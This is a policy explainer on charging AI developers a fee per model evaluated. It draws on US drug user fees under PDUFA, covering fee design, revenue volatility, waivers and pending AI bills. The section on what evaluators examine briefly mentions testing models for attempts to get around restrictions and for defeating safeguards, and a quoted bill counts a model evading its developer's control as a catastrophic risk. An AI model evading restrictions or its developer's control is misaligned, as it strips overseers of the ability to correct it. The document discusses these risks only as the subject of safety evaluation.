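# Charging AI developers a fee for each model evaluated, and what US prescription drug user fees show

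## What is a per-release evaluation fee, and has anyone proposed one?

A per-release evaluation fee is a charge that an AI developer would pay each time it submits a model for outside safety assessment. It is a type of user fee, which a regulated company pays to the agency that reviews or oversees it. The closest long-running American example is the fee that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) when they apply to sell a new drug. The agency uses the money to review applications. Several proposals before Congress in 2026 would put the most capable AI models through some form of outside assessment, which would need funding.

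*Economics of Federal User Fees* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) distinguishes user fees from taxes by whether the payer has a choice. A visitor chooses to enter a national park and pays at the gate, whereas the government can compel people to pay a tax. A charge for evaluating an AI model falls somewhere between the two. A developer can avoid it by keeping the model off the market, but has little choice if the law requires evaluation before release.

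Fees also differ in what triggers them. In December 2023, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted a recommendation that distinguishes transactional fees from periodic ones. A company owes a transactional fee when it requests something, such as a review or a license, and a periodic fee at regular intervals. The per-release fee is transactional, while an annual fee that a developer would pay for being regulated, however many models it submitted, is periodic. A statute may fix the amount of a fee, supply a formula for it, or give the agency only a standard for setting it, such as recovering all or part of the agency's costs.

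Suppose an evaluation office costs $100 million a year, and five developers submit 40 models between them. With equal annual fees, each developer would pay $20 million, and submitting another model would not raise anyone's bill. With per-release fees, developers would pay $2.5 million for each model, including any beyond the 40. Both systems would raise $100 million from 40 models, but per-release revenue would depend on the number of submissions. If developers found a way to submit only 20, the office would have to double its fee or operate on half the money.

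Erika Lietzan, the law professor who wrote the study behind the ACUS recommendation, summarized the study in *User Fees Imposed by Federal Agencies* (2024), in The Regulatory Review. She noted that designers of fee programs have usually defended transactional fees as economically efficient. But she also wrote that an agency funded entirely by fees may neglect waivers that would benefit society but take staff time to administer. She added that public confidence in an agency may suffer if people come to believe that industry has captured it, which can be a reason to structure a fee differently or not to collect one.

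A developer can instead hire its own evaluator, much as a listed company hires its auditor. The developer then negotiates the price and can switch evaluators the next year, so an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Under a user fee, the developer still pays, but the agency can decide who does the testing and what they look for.

### What the evaluator examines

In an outside evaluation, the developer lets people who do not work for it use the model, often before its public release and sometimes with its safeguards switched off so that they can see what it is able to do. The evaluators give the model tasks, such as breaking into a test network, answering questions a weapon maker would ask, or working on its own for hours while they watch for attempts to get around restrictions. They may also try to defeat the safeguards. They then report what they found, and what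 they could not test, to the developer, a regulator or the public.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the largest AI developers, addresses similar dangers. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of several ways, such as helping someone build or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

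It is harder to say what counts as one model. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large initial training run produces a *base model*. During the run, engineers save copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions and decline some requests, and sell the result under a name and a number. A *point release* is an updated version under the same family name, such as 5.2 after 5.1. A *fine-tuned variant* is an existing model trained further for a narrower purpose or a different behavior, such as writing code or answering customers' complaints. Many products can come from one base model, so an authority that charges by the model has to decide which of them to count.

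### Who evaluates models in the United States, and who pays

The federal government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress funds it through appropriations, and developers have given it access to models under voluntary agreements. It is doubtful that CAISI could handle mandatory evaluations. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for CAISI to evaluate models before release and concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A per-release fee is attractive here because income would rise with the number of models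 to test.

Private evaluators work alongside CAISI, and their client is usually the developer. That market is about to grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The developers choose and pay the auditors.

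Since June 2026 the government has also been reviewing new models, though no statute sets out the process. President Trump's executive order of June 2 expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models and declined to publish it.

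Adam Conner put this sequence together in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that a company that has watched a competitor lose its product will treat a request as an order. Conner is a critic of the administration, and the wording of the June order counts against his argument. But his case rests mostly on public acts and OpenAI's own statements, and Hashim and colleagues likewise describe a bill that requires approval before release as, in effect, formalizing current practice. Conner describes a delay for OpenAI but no fee.

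### Fee powers in the bills

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, was the most generous to CAISI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* sets out funding of $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029, plus fees from auditors and large frontier developers. A Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax described the fees more narrowly, as charges for licensing auditors. The draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and made it something close to a regulator. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance.

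Even so, CAISI would have licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to do the main assessments, and every large frontier developer would have had to retain at least one. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defended this in a Q&A on the draft, arguing that private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology was less sure about relying on private assessors. It suggested that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover.

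The sponsors removed most of the funding when they recast the draft as the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill assigns the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but authorizes no appropriation for the office. Its fees cover only the cost of administering disclosure statements from large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each developer must file a statement giving its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and renew it every year, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a model or the information changes materially.

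So the fee pays for a register. A developer would not owe more for releasing ten models in a year than for releasing one, but it could not lawfully operate a frontier model without having paid. A developer that fails to pay on time faces a penalty of $10,000 a day.

Developers pay for the costly work through private contracts. Every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months. These reports assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and risk mitigation are adequate, and they do not have to be timed to model releases.

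The drafters recognized the danger of letting developers pay their own examiners. Neither the developer nor its auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's results. A verification organization must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It can lose its license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. Because the developer still picks the firm, these rules address bribery and concealment more directly than the firm's wish to keep a client.

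The July FRONTIER text requires a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Congress could charge a fee for each such deployment without defining a new trigger, but the sponsors included only the duty to publish.

Three newer proposals are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Hashim and colleagues closely compare who would test models and who could stop a release under each. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release, and like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would leave testing to independent verification organizations. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models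 before both internal and external deployment. Neither the comparison nor the announcement of the SAFE outline, the Office of Rep. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions fees.

No federal bill appears to charge a developer for each model evaluated. The wording of the July FRONTIER Act's fee clause settles this for that bill. The answer is provisional for the three newer proposals, since news reports and press releases often leave out fee clauses. The question matters most for SAFE, because the government would do the testing itself and would have to fund it.

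### The comparison with the FDA

People in Washington have cited the FDA as a model for AI regulation since at least May 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged a Senate subcommittee to require an FDA-like safety review before AI systems go into wide use. The model is appealing because a drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, which puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the product best and stands to profit from it. Officials can refuse approval, and the industry's fees help pay for reviewers whom Congress might not otherwise fund. Such fees would be useful to an AI evaluator with a small budget and a handful of very rich companies to examine.

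Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define "approval regulation" as a regime in which a company must run a minimum of experiments on its product and the government grants or withholds a license based at least partly on the results. They argue that such a regime would suit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically.

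Part of their argument is that approval works best when experiments can estimate a risk, as a clinical trial does by counting side effects among patients. Regulators of frontier AI face what economists call Knightian uncertainty, meaning they cannot put probabilities on the outcomes and may not be able to list them. A model can also harm people who never used it, for example by helping someone attack a power grid, whereas a drug's side effects fall mainly on the person who takes it.

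The other difficulties Carpenter and Ezell raise concern the product and its makers. A drug application has a single sponsor, but responsibility for an AI system may be divided among the company that trained the base model, another that fine-tuned it and a third that deployed it. The AI product to be regulated is also hard to define. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they suggest that governments learn how to overcome these difficulties from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

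Much of this concerns the power to refuse a license, which an agency wouldn't need in order to charge for evaluations. Uncertainty about harms makes a test less informative, but the agency can still charge for it. The difficulty of defining the product is a more serious problem for a fee. The FDA can charge per application because each application names a particular drug. Under a per-release fee, a developer that ships a new model in March, a point release in June and a coding variant in July would owe one fee or three, depending on what counts as a release, which no one has yet defined.

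## How does the US drug application fee work, and why does it supply only a fifth of the money?

The FDA's application fee for a drug that needs clinical data is $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The law requires the FDA to set these fees so that they bring in only 20 percent of what the industry pays under PDUFA. The other 80 percent comes from the program fee, a yearly charge on drugs already approved. The split exists mainly because the number of applications rises and falls, while the FDA has to pay its reviewers every year.

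### The 1992 bargain

The FDA opposed user fees for decades. According to *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, an official FDA history by Woodcock and Junod, officials argued from the 1950s on that drug review protected the public, so the public should pay for it through taxes. In a 1983 study, the FDA also warned that revenue forecasts based on past submissions might be wrong and that the agency would come to depend on the fees "for its very existence." Drug companies opposed fees too, particularly those the Reagan administration proposed each year from 1985, which would have replaced money from Congress and gone toward reducing the deficit.

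Meanwhile, reviews were slow, taking a median of 29 months in the late 1980s, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background*, a briefing from the biotechnology industry's trade group. Woodcock and Junod credit Gerald Mossinghoff, president of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, with breaking the impasse. He had come from the Patent Office, which was funded entirely by application fees. His association agreed to support a fee if it was reasonable, added to the FDA's existing budget, paid only for drug and biologics review, and formed part of a long-term commitment to improve the process. Companies also expected to gain, because approval even a month sooner would save them more than the fee.

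In return, the FDA promised to clear its backlog and accepted review goals, which are deadlines for acting on a given share of applications. The deadlines were six months for priority drugs and twelve for others. The FDA could meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, so companies were paying for a decision by a certain date rather than for approval. The goal for standard applications is now ten months, counted from the end of a 60-day filing period.

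Congress wrote the industry's first condition into the statute as minimum levels of public funding. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* lists three tests the agency must pass each year before it can collect and spend the fees. Its overall appropriation for salaries and expenses must at least match the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. An appropriations act must specify the amount of the fees. And the FDA must spend at least as much of its appropriated money on drug review as it did in 1997, also adjusted for inflation.

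The floors are low. In fiscal 2025 the FDA had to spend at least $288 million of appropriated money on drug review, and it spent $399 million. It spent another $1.36 billion from fees, or 77 percent of the program's cost. So the fees add to appropriations, as the companies wanted, but the program has also become as dependent on them as feared in the 1983 study.

Congress authorizes the fees for only five years at a time. It renewed them in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022, each time after the FDA and industry had negotiated new goals and fee terms. The current law expires on September 30, 2027. Without a renewal, BIO points out, the FDA would then lose its power to collect fees, and layoff notices for thousands of reviewers were prepared as earlier deadlines approached. The law firm Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) gives the timetable for the next renewal. In August the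 FDA published proposed terms for 2028 through 2032, and it must send final recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027. A senior FDA official does not expect the midterm elections to derail the renewal, according to *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

### One application, from submission to market

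Suppose a company that already sells two drugs applies in fiscal 2027 to sell a third. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page, the fee is $4,600,753 if approval requires clinical data on safety or effectiveness, and $2,300,376 if it does not. Studies that only measure how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, or compare that amount between two products, do not count as clinical data for this purpose. Payment is due on submission. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees*, the FDA will not accept the application for filing until the company has paid all the PDUFA fees it owes, including any overdue annual fees on its older drugs.

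The FDA then decides whether the application is complete enough to review. If the agency refuses to file the application, or the company withdraws it before that decision, the FDA refunds 75 percent of the fee and keeps about $1.15 million. The company owes the full fee again when it resubmits, so one refusal or withdrawal brings its total to about $5.75 million. Congress added the rule about paying again in 2007.

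The rules are much more lenient once the FDA has accepted the application for filing. If reviewers then reject the drug, or the company withdraws the application before approval, the company can resubmit the same product without paying another fee. A company that withdraws after filing may get some money back, but only if the FDA has done no substantial work on the application, and the agency's decision on that is final.

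This is roughly the reverse of an idea the FDA considered in the 1980s. Woodcock and Junod report that the agency's parent department suggested making the first review free and charging for later ones, to discourage what it called nuisance applications. Officials conceded that the FDA itself often asked for new data. Under the current rules, a company loses money for submitting an application too incomplete to review, but not for submitting one that fails the review. An AI evaluator would similarly have to decide whether to charge a developer again for resubmitting a model it repaired after a bad result.

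Some applicants pay nothing. The law exempts:

- drugs for rare diseases, known as orphan drugs, unless the application also covers a use that is not for a rare disease;
- skin-test products that help diagnose allergies and some infections.

The FDA also grants waivers or reductions for:

- a small business's first application, if the business and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market;
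- cases where a waiver is necessary to protect public health;
- cases where the fee would be a significant barrier to innovation, because of the applicant's limited resources or other circumstances.

If the FDA approves the drug, its maker starts paying an annual program fee, which is $416,857 per product for fiscal 2027. Each strength counts as a separate product, up to five per application. The maker of a drug sold in three strengths therefore pays $1.25 million a year, and within four years has paid more in program fees than it did for the original application. The fee stops when the FDA's list of approved drugs includes an equivalent product, such as a generic copy. It also doesn't apply to large-volume injectable fluids, skin tests, or orphan drugs from companies with less than $50 million in revenue.

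The FDA pools PDUFA fees and spends them on anything the law counts as part of drug review, including meetings with companies before they apply and inspections of their factories. A company's payment therefore doesn't buy hours of a reviewer's time, and the FDA describes the charges as "not a fee for service."

### From a third to a fifth

The first PDUFA had three fees, and each supplied a third of the revenue. Companies paid for each application and for each supplement (a request to change an approved drug, for example by adding a use) that needed clinical data. They also paid an annual establishment fee for each factory and an annual product fee for each drug on the market, with allowances for smaller companies.

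David Kessler, then FDA commissioner, had led meetings with Patent Office managers about how to structure the fees. Woodcock and Junod give two reasons for holding application fees to a third. Relying on application fees alone would have exposed the agency to the "ebbs and flows of industry submissions," and would have made each application too expensive for some companies. As a side effect, the product fee made companies report what they were actually selling, which let the FDA remove outdated entries from its database.

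The 2017 renewal changed the structure for the first time. Congress merged the establishment and product fees into the program fee, set at 80 percent of revenue, and cut application fees to 20 percent. The FDA recorded in minutes of its negotiations with industry that the changes were meant to improve "financial predictability, transparency, and stability." BioPharm International's *Manufacturers Face Major Changes Under PDUFA VI* explains more bluntly that application income could vary from year to year and the FDA wanted to rely on it less. The trade magazine also reported that the new structure was meant to limit the growth of fees.

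Supplement fees were eliminated. In their last year, the fee for a supplement with clinical data was $1,019,050, half the full application fee. According to BioPharm International, the FDA had found supplement fees difficult to administer, and they had never raised much money. Dropping them was also supposed to encourage manufacturers to update their labels.

The change tied fees less closely to the events that create work. *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) reports that in fiscal 2024 the FDA's two review centers handled 127 original applications, 281 supplements about effectiveness, 1,108 about labeling and 3,296 about manufacturing, along with nearly 5,000 meetings or written replies in place of meetings. An original application takes far more work than a label change, so these counts overstate the share of work that comes from other requests. But a drug that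 has been on the market for years still creates work for reviewers, and an annual fee charges its maker for that work without a separate price for each request.

Pharmaceutical Executive's *Major Changes Ahead Drug User Fees* reported a concern that higher annual fees might lead companies to drop older drugs that barely made a profit. A related problem, that some personalized therapies come in ten or more formulations, led to the cap of five program fees per application.

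The proposed terms for 2028 would bring back a supplement fee in one case. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a company whose orphan drug was exempt from the application fee would pay half the full fee when it first asked to add a use outside rare diseases. The proposal would also halve the application fee for drugs with data from at least one early-stage US trial begun after October 1, 2027. That discount reflects the Trump administration's wish to bring drug development to the United States and has little to do with the cost of review.

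### How much the income varies

The old three-way split had not kept fees steady. The full application fee fell by $336,100, or 14 percent, from $2,374,200 in fiscal 2016 (FDA, 2015) to $2,038,100 in fiscal 2017, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2017* (2016). At least part of the cut was a correction for earlier surpluses. The law then in force required the FDA to reduce the 2017 fees by any amount by which its total collections since 2013 exceeded what Congress had appropriated.

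The number of fee-paying applications changes considerably from year to year. The FDA counts them in full-fee equivalents, so an application without clinical data counts as half. There were 80 in fiscal 2019, 57 in 2020, 79 in 2021 and 45 in 2022. The FDA says the count has been more variable since the COVID pandemic. It attributes the changes in income to both the number of submissions and the number of applicants who owe nothing.

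Because some applications are exempt, income from applications can rise by half while the number of drugs to review hardly changes, even if the fee stays the same. The FDA received about 121 full-fee equivalents in fiscal 2022 and 119 in fiscal 2025, counting both paying and non-paying applications. Of these, 45 paid in 2022 and 68 in 2025.

The figures come from the financial report and the FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*. The percentages compare what the FDA collected with the targets it used to set the fees.

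| Fiscal year | Application fee target | Application fees collected | Difference | Program fees, difference | All fees, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $262.1 million | $160.5 million | −39% | +5% | −4% |
| 2024 | $284.4 million | $214.1 million | −25% | +6% | −0.1% |
| 2025 | $295.7 million | $293.1 million | −1% | −5% | −4% |

In 2023 the FDA's income from application fees was more than $100 million below target, but its total fee income was only 4 percent short. If application fees had supplied all the money, the same proportional shortfall in those fees would have cost the FDA about half a billion dollars. Income from the program fee is much steadier because companies pay it on around 2,800 products, most of which were on the market the year before.

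The FDA also mistakenly set the application fee too low for fiscal 2023 and 2024. It sets the fee by dividing a fifth of its revenue target by the number of paying applications it expects, which it estimates from past years. For those two years, it forgot to take refunds out of the historical counts, as it acknowledged in a footnote to the 2026 notice, so its estimates were too high. The target and the fee for 2023 imply that the FDA expected about 81 paying applications, but it received 49.5. The error probably explains less than half of that gap, since even the corrected counts for 2015 through 2021 average 74.

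The 2026 notice shows the calculation done properly:

1. The revenue target for the year was $1,556,038,000.
2. A fifth of that is $311,207,600.
3. The average number of paying applications over the ten years from 2015 through 2024 was 66.469.
4. Dividing the second figure by the third gives a full fee of $4,682,003.

This formula makes the fee rise when applications fall. The full fee rose 44 percent in the three years after fiscal 2023, when it was about $3.24 million, while the revenue target rose only 19 percent. Much of the increase came from dividing by a smaller number of applications. Averaging over ten years softens the effect, but it also delays the fee's response to a lasting change. The average was 76 applications a year in the first half of that period and 57 in the second.

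The FDA keeps a reserve to get through lean years. Current law requires it to raise fees if the reserve would fall below ten weeks of operating costs and to lower them if it would exceed fourteen. The upper limit is probably why fees fell slightly for fiscal 2027. *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (Lachman Consultants, 2026) suggests two possible causes for the drop: recent staff cuts at the FDA or a recovery in paying applications. A recovery is unlikely to be the cause, because the ten-year average of paying applications would have slipped to about 65 when 2025 replaced 2015, a strong year, and a lower average raises the fee. Staff cuts better fit the FDA's financial plan, which projected lower payroll spending from fees in 2026 and a growing balance, and expected the reserve rule to force a reduction in 2027.

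### What the same arithmetic means for a few AI developers

Some of this variation is unavoidable when an agency charges for a small number of events. If companies decide independently of one another when to submit applications, the number submitted in a year follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year falls from the average, is the square root of the average.

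If the agency expects N submissions and charges a fee F for each, its expected income is N × F and the standard deviation of that income is √N × F. Dividing the second by the first gives the variation as a share of income:

√N × F ÷ (N × F) = 1/√N

Charging a higher fee raises income but does not make it steadier relative to its size. Only a larger number of submissions does that. Income would typically vary by about 12 percent with the FDA's 66 applications, compared with 29 percent with 12 submissions.

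Those figures assume that nothing affects all the companies at once, which is not true of drugs. The FDA's counts from 2015 through 2024 varied by about 21 percent, well above the 12 percent that independent arrivals would produce. If arrivals were independent and averaged 66 a year, a year as bad as 2022 would come less than once in a century. Ten years is a short record, and part of the variation comes from lower counts in recent years rather than chance. But a pandemic or a shortage of investment can delay many drugs together, and a change in how many applicants qualify for exemptions affects income in the same way.

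Independent sources of variation combine by adding their squares. The shared influences on drug companies must therefore contribute about 17 percent to raise the total variation from 12 percent to 21 percent, since 12² + 17² is roughly 21². If AI developers faced shared influences of the same size, the income of a regulator with 12 submissions a year would vary by about 34 percent instead of 29.

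The actual variation could be larger or smaller than that. A handful of developers might release models on regular schedules, which would make the count steadier than chance would. They also watch each other closely and buy from the same chip suppliers, so they might speed up or slow down together. If there are only five developers, one company skipping a year could remove a fifth or more of the submissions. The formula is a reasonable starting point for a budget, but it shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

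If the $100 million evaluation office from the earlier example expected 12 submissions instead of 40, it would have to charge $8.3 million for each. Even if submissions arrived independently of one another, about one year in six would bring eight or fewer, leaving the office with at most two-thirds of its budget. A typical swing in fee revenue would be $29 million, or 15 weeks of spending, which is more than the largest reserve the law lets the FDA keep. The office could not easily save money by dismissing staff in a slow year, because it would need the same specialists when the next model arrived.

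If the office followed the FDA and raised only a fifth of its budget from submissions, the typical swing would shrink to about $6 million. The remaining $80 million would have to come from an annual charge. The FDA spreads its annual charge over thousands of products, but the AI office would have to collect $16 million from each of five companies. It would know at the start of the year who owed the money, which is an advantage over waiting for releases. But it would still face a large shortfall if one of the five merged with another or stopped building frontier models.

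## Did the fees change what drug companies submit, and when?

FDA officials predicted in the 1950s that fees would stop some companies from applying to sell new drugs. The yearly number of applications did not fall after Congress introduced fees in 1992, but this is weak evidence that companies ignored the fees, because faster reviews were introduced at the same time and about half of recent applications were exempt. The clearest signs that companies responded to the fees come from products that earn little and from companies that could avoid the fee by first seeking approval for a rare disease.

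Woodcock and Junod trace the prediction to Commissioner Charles Crawford, who thought fees would discourage companies, especially small ones, from filing. Marion Folsom, whose department oversaw the FDA, also warned in 1958 that fees would create hardship for small manufacturers. Neither had data, because nobody had yet charged for reviewing a drug.

### Application counts before and after 1992

An FDA table, *Number of NDAs Received by Calendar Year*, lists yearly totals of new drug applications from 1970 through 2006. The agency received 100 in 1992 and 99 in 1993, the first full calendar year of fees, and the number then rose to 128 in 1997. The average was 111 a year in the five years before fees and 116 in the five years after. A little of the increase may come from a change in counting, because from 1994 the FDA included applications that companies had resubmitted after a refusal or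 a withdrawal.

The result also depends on which years one compares. The fee period looks like a decline from 1985 through 1987, when applications averaged 137 a year, but a recovery from 1990 through 1992, when they averaged 103. Applications had already fallen from 269 in 1983 to 98 in 1990 without any fee. The number changed by more than ten in six of the seven years from 1986 through 1992, so nobody could tell from these totals whether fees had deterred ten applications a year.

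The average time to approval was also falling, from 33 months in 1987 to 19 months in 1992, according to *FDA Drug Approval* (1995), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. To meet the goals that came with the fees, the FDA then hired nearly 600 reviewers and upgraded its system for tracking applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. A company filing in 1995 paid a fee that it would not have owed in 1990, but it could also expect an earlier answer, which the industry considered worth more than the fee. The before-and-after count therefore measures the combined effect of the fee, which could have discouraged some applications, and the faster reviews, which could have attracted others.

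Supplements offer a slightly better comparison, because in the 1990s companies paid fees only for those that needed clinical data. Supplements about effectiveness, which usually need such data, rose 58 percent between fiscal 1993 and 1997, from 100 to 158. Manufacturing supplements, which rarely do, rose 28 percent, from 1,248 to 1,597. If the fees had been a strong deterrent, effectiveness supplements should have grown more slowly than manufacturing supplements. But companies may have had other reasons to seek new uses for their drugs in those years, so the comparison is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

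The application fee rose steeply after fiscal 2023, following several years with few paying applications. The formula raises the fee after years with few payers, so the high fees were mostly a result of few paying applications rather than the reason for them. When industry negotiators raised concerns about the size of the fee in November 2025, the FDA (2025) replied that variation in the number of payers since about 2020 had been the biggest factor in the increase.

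Between fiscal 2023 and 2025, the fee rose by about a third, from $3.24 million to $4.3 million. Applications charged a fee rose from 49.5 to 68 full-fee equivalents, while the total, including exempt applications, barely changed. The fee was probably not driving companies' decisions in those years.

### Why the same fee matters to some companies and not others

Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug, including failures, commonly range from under $1 billion to more than $2 billion. The current fee of $4.6 million is less than half a percent of $1 billion. The fee is a larger share of the cost for a new form of an existing drug, which is much cheaper to develop.

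By the time a company is ready to apply, though, it has already spent most of that money and cannot get it back. It has to compare the fee with what the drug would earn. Suppose an application has a 70 percent chance of approval, which is roughly the share of applications the FDA was approving in 1983. The fee is worth paying if

0.7 × profit after approval > $4.6 million,

which means a profit of about $6.6 million or more over the life of the drug. A large company would rarely have taken a drug through clinical trials for less. The fee would change its decision only about a product that it barely wanted to sell.

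A first-time applicant may have trouble paying the fee even if it expects the same profit. The fee is due on submission, and a standard review takes about a year, during which the company may have no income. If it has $15 million in the bank, the fee is nearly a third of that. Investors may cover the fee, but they will want something in return. A company that runs out of money during the review may have to sell the drug cheaply to a larger company.

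Congress dealt with most of this problem by waiving the fee for a small business's first application. The waiver does not cover a second application or, as the FDA (2025) confirmed during the renewal talks, the annual program fee. These gaps may help explain why officials still worry about the cost. Eglovitch (2025), in *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*, reported that Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, wanted lower fees to reduce the barrier for small companies, individual inventors and academics.

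Patch tests, which doctors use to find out which substances give a patient a rash, are the best-documented case in which fees may have prevented applications. They became subject to PDUFA fees under the 2022 renewal. In the November 2025 talks, the FDA described them as low-revenue products whose makers were unlikely to apply for additional allergens given the fees. This is the agency's judgment. A count of missing applications would be hard to produce because an application that a company never files leaves no record. But the judgment is consistent with the profit calculation, and the FDA was arguing for giving up revenue.

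### Who files without paying

The FDA breaks down applications by whether the applicant paid. All the figures are in full-fee equivalents.

| Fiscal year | Rare-disease exemptions | Small-business waivers | Other waivers | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 40.8 | 20.8 | 4.5 | 81.3 |
| 2020 | 59.8 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
| 2021 | 46.8 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 78.9 |
| 2022 | 52.8 | 20.8 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| 2023 | 45.6 | 24.0 | 1.5 | 49.5 |
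| 2024 | 48.6 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 52.9 |
| 2025 | 39.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 68.0 |
| Total | 333.5 | 126.0 | 17.5 | 432.4 |

Companies paid fees for only 48 percent of these applications. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act Waivers, Reductions, and Refunds* (2019) explains that the law sets the revenue target regardless of exemptions, so each waiver tends to raise the fee for later applicants. If every company had still applied and had paid, the fee could have been less than half as high.

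Small-business waivers covered 14 percent of the applications. The number of waivers fell from 24 in 2023 to 10 in 2025, even though a waiver was worth a third more by then. It seems to depend on how many small companies have a drug ready to submit, and little on the size of the fee. The table doesn't show how many of those companies would have applied without a waiver. Comparing companies just below the 500-employee limit with companies just above it could help answer that, though there may be too few of either for a reliable answer.

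To get an innovation or public-health waiver, a company has to show that the product or its other work is innovative, or that the product protects public health. The FDA also looks at the finances of the company and its affiliates. These waivers make up only 2 percent of the applications. That low share may not mean that fees seldom hold back important drugs, because the rare-disease and small-business provisions already cover many of the companies that would qualify, and others may find it easier to pay than to prove hardship.

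The rare-disease exemption is the largest, at 37 percent, and it gives companies a reason to change the order in which they seek approval for a drug's uses. A company with a drug for one rare disease and one common disease would owe the full fee if it put both uses in the same application. If it applied for the rare disease first and added the common one later through a supplement, it would pay no fee for either, because Congress abolished supplement fees in 2017. The FDA (2025) pointed out that such a drug could also continue to avoid the annual program fee.

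It is unclear how often companies do this to save money. The FDA told industry that it knew of a few drugs since 2018 that had won approval for a rare disease and later for a common one. Those companies may have had better reasons than the fee for choosing that order. Rare-disease status also brings seven years of market exclusivity and a tax credit, which can be worth far more than the fee, and the rare-disease trials may have finished first. A company that delayed a use with a large market to avoid a $4.6 million fee would usually lose money.

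A flat fee should also encourage bundling, since a second strength or use costs nothing extra if it is part of the same application. There is even less evidence on whether this happened. A combined application counts once in the yearly total, so the totals don't show how many products or uses companies put into each application. The rare-disease case shows that the rules can also reward splitting, depending on which documents trigger a charge.

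### More complete applications, and the October deadline

Four years into the program, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Performance Report* (1996) credited PDUFA with better applications and treated the number that the FDA refused to review as a key measure of quality. As of October 1, 1996, the FDA had refused to review only six of the drug and biologics applications submitted in the fiscal year that had just ended. It received 120 new drug applications in calendar 1996, so the refusal rate was around 5 percent at most. The rate may have risen afterward, because the FDA has 60 days to decide and would not yet have ruled on every application that arrived in August and September.

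There is good reason to believe that applications improved, though the small number of refusals does not show this by itself. Officials may have become more willing to accept what they received, and the department had an interest in presenting the program as a success. But according to Woodcock and Junod, companies used to submit unfinished applications and complete them in the queue, counting on the FDA not to act quickly. They could no longer do this once reviewers began to read applications promptly.

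The deadlines probably affected submissions more than the fees did. A company whose application is refused now forfeits about $1.15 million, which is a reason to check the file carefully. It also loses the months it takes to fix and resubmit the application, and for most drugs that time is worth more than the forfeited money. Both incentives began in the 1990s and encourage careful submissions, so we can't separate their effects using the refusal figures.

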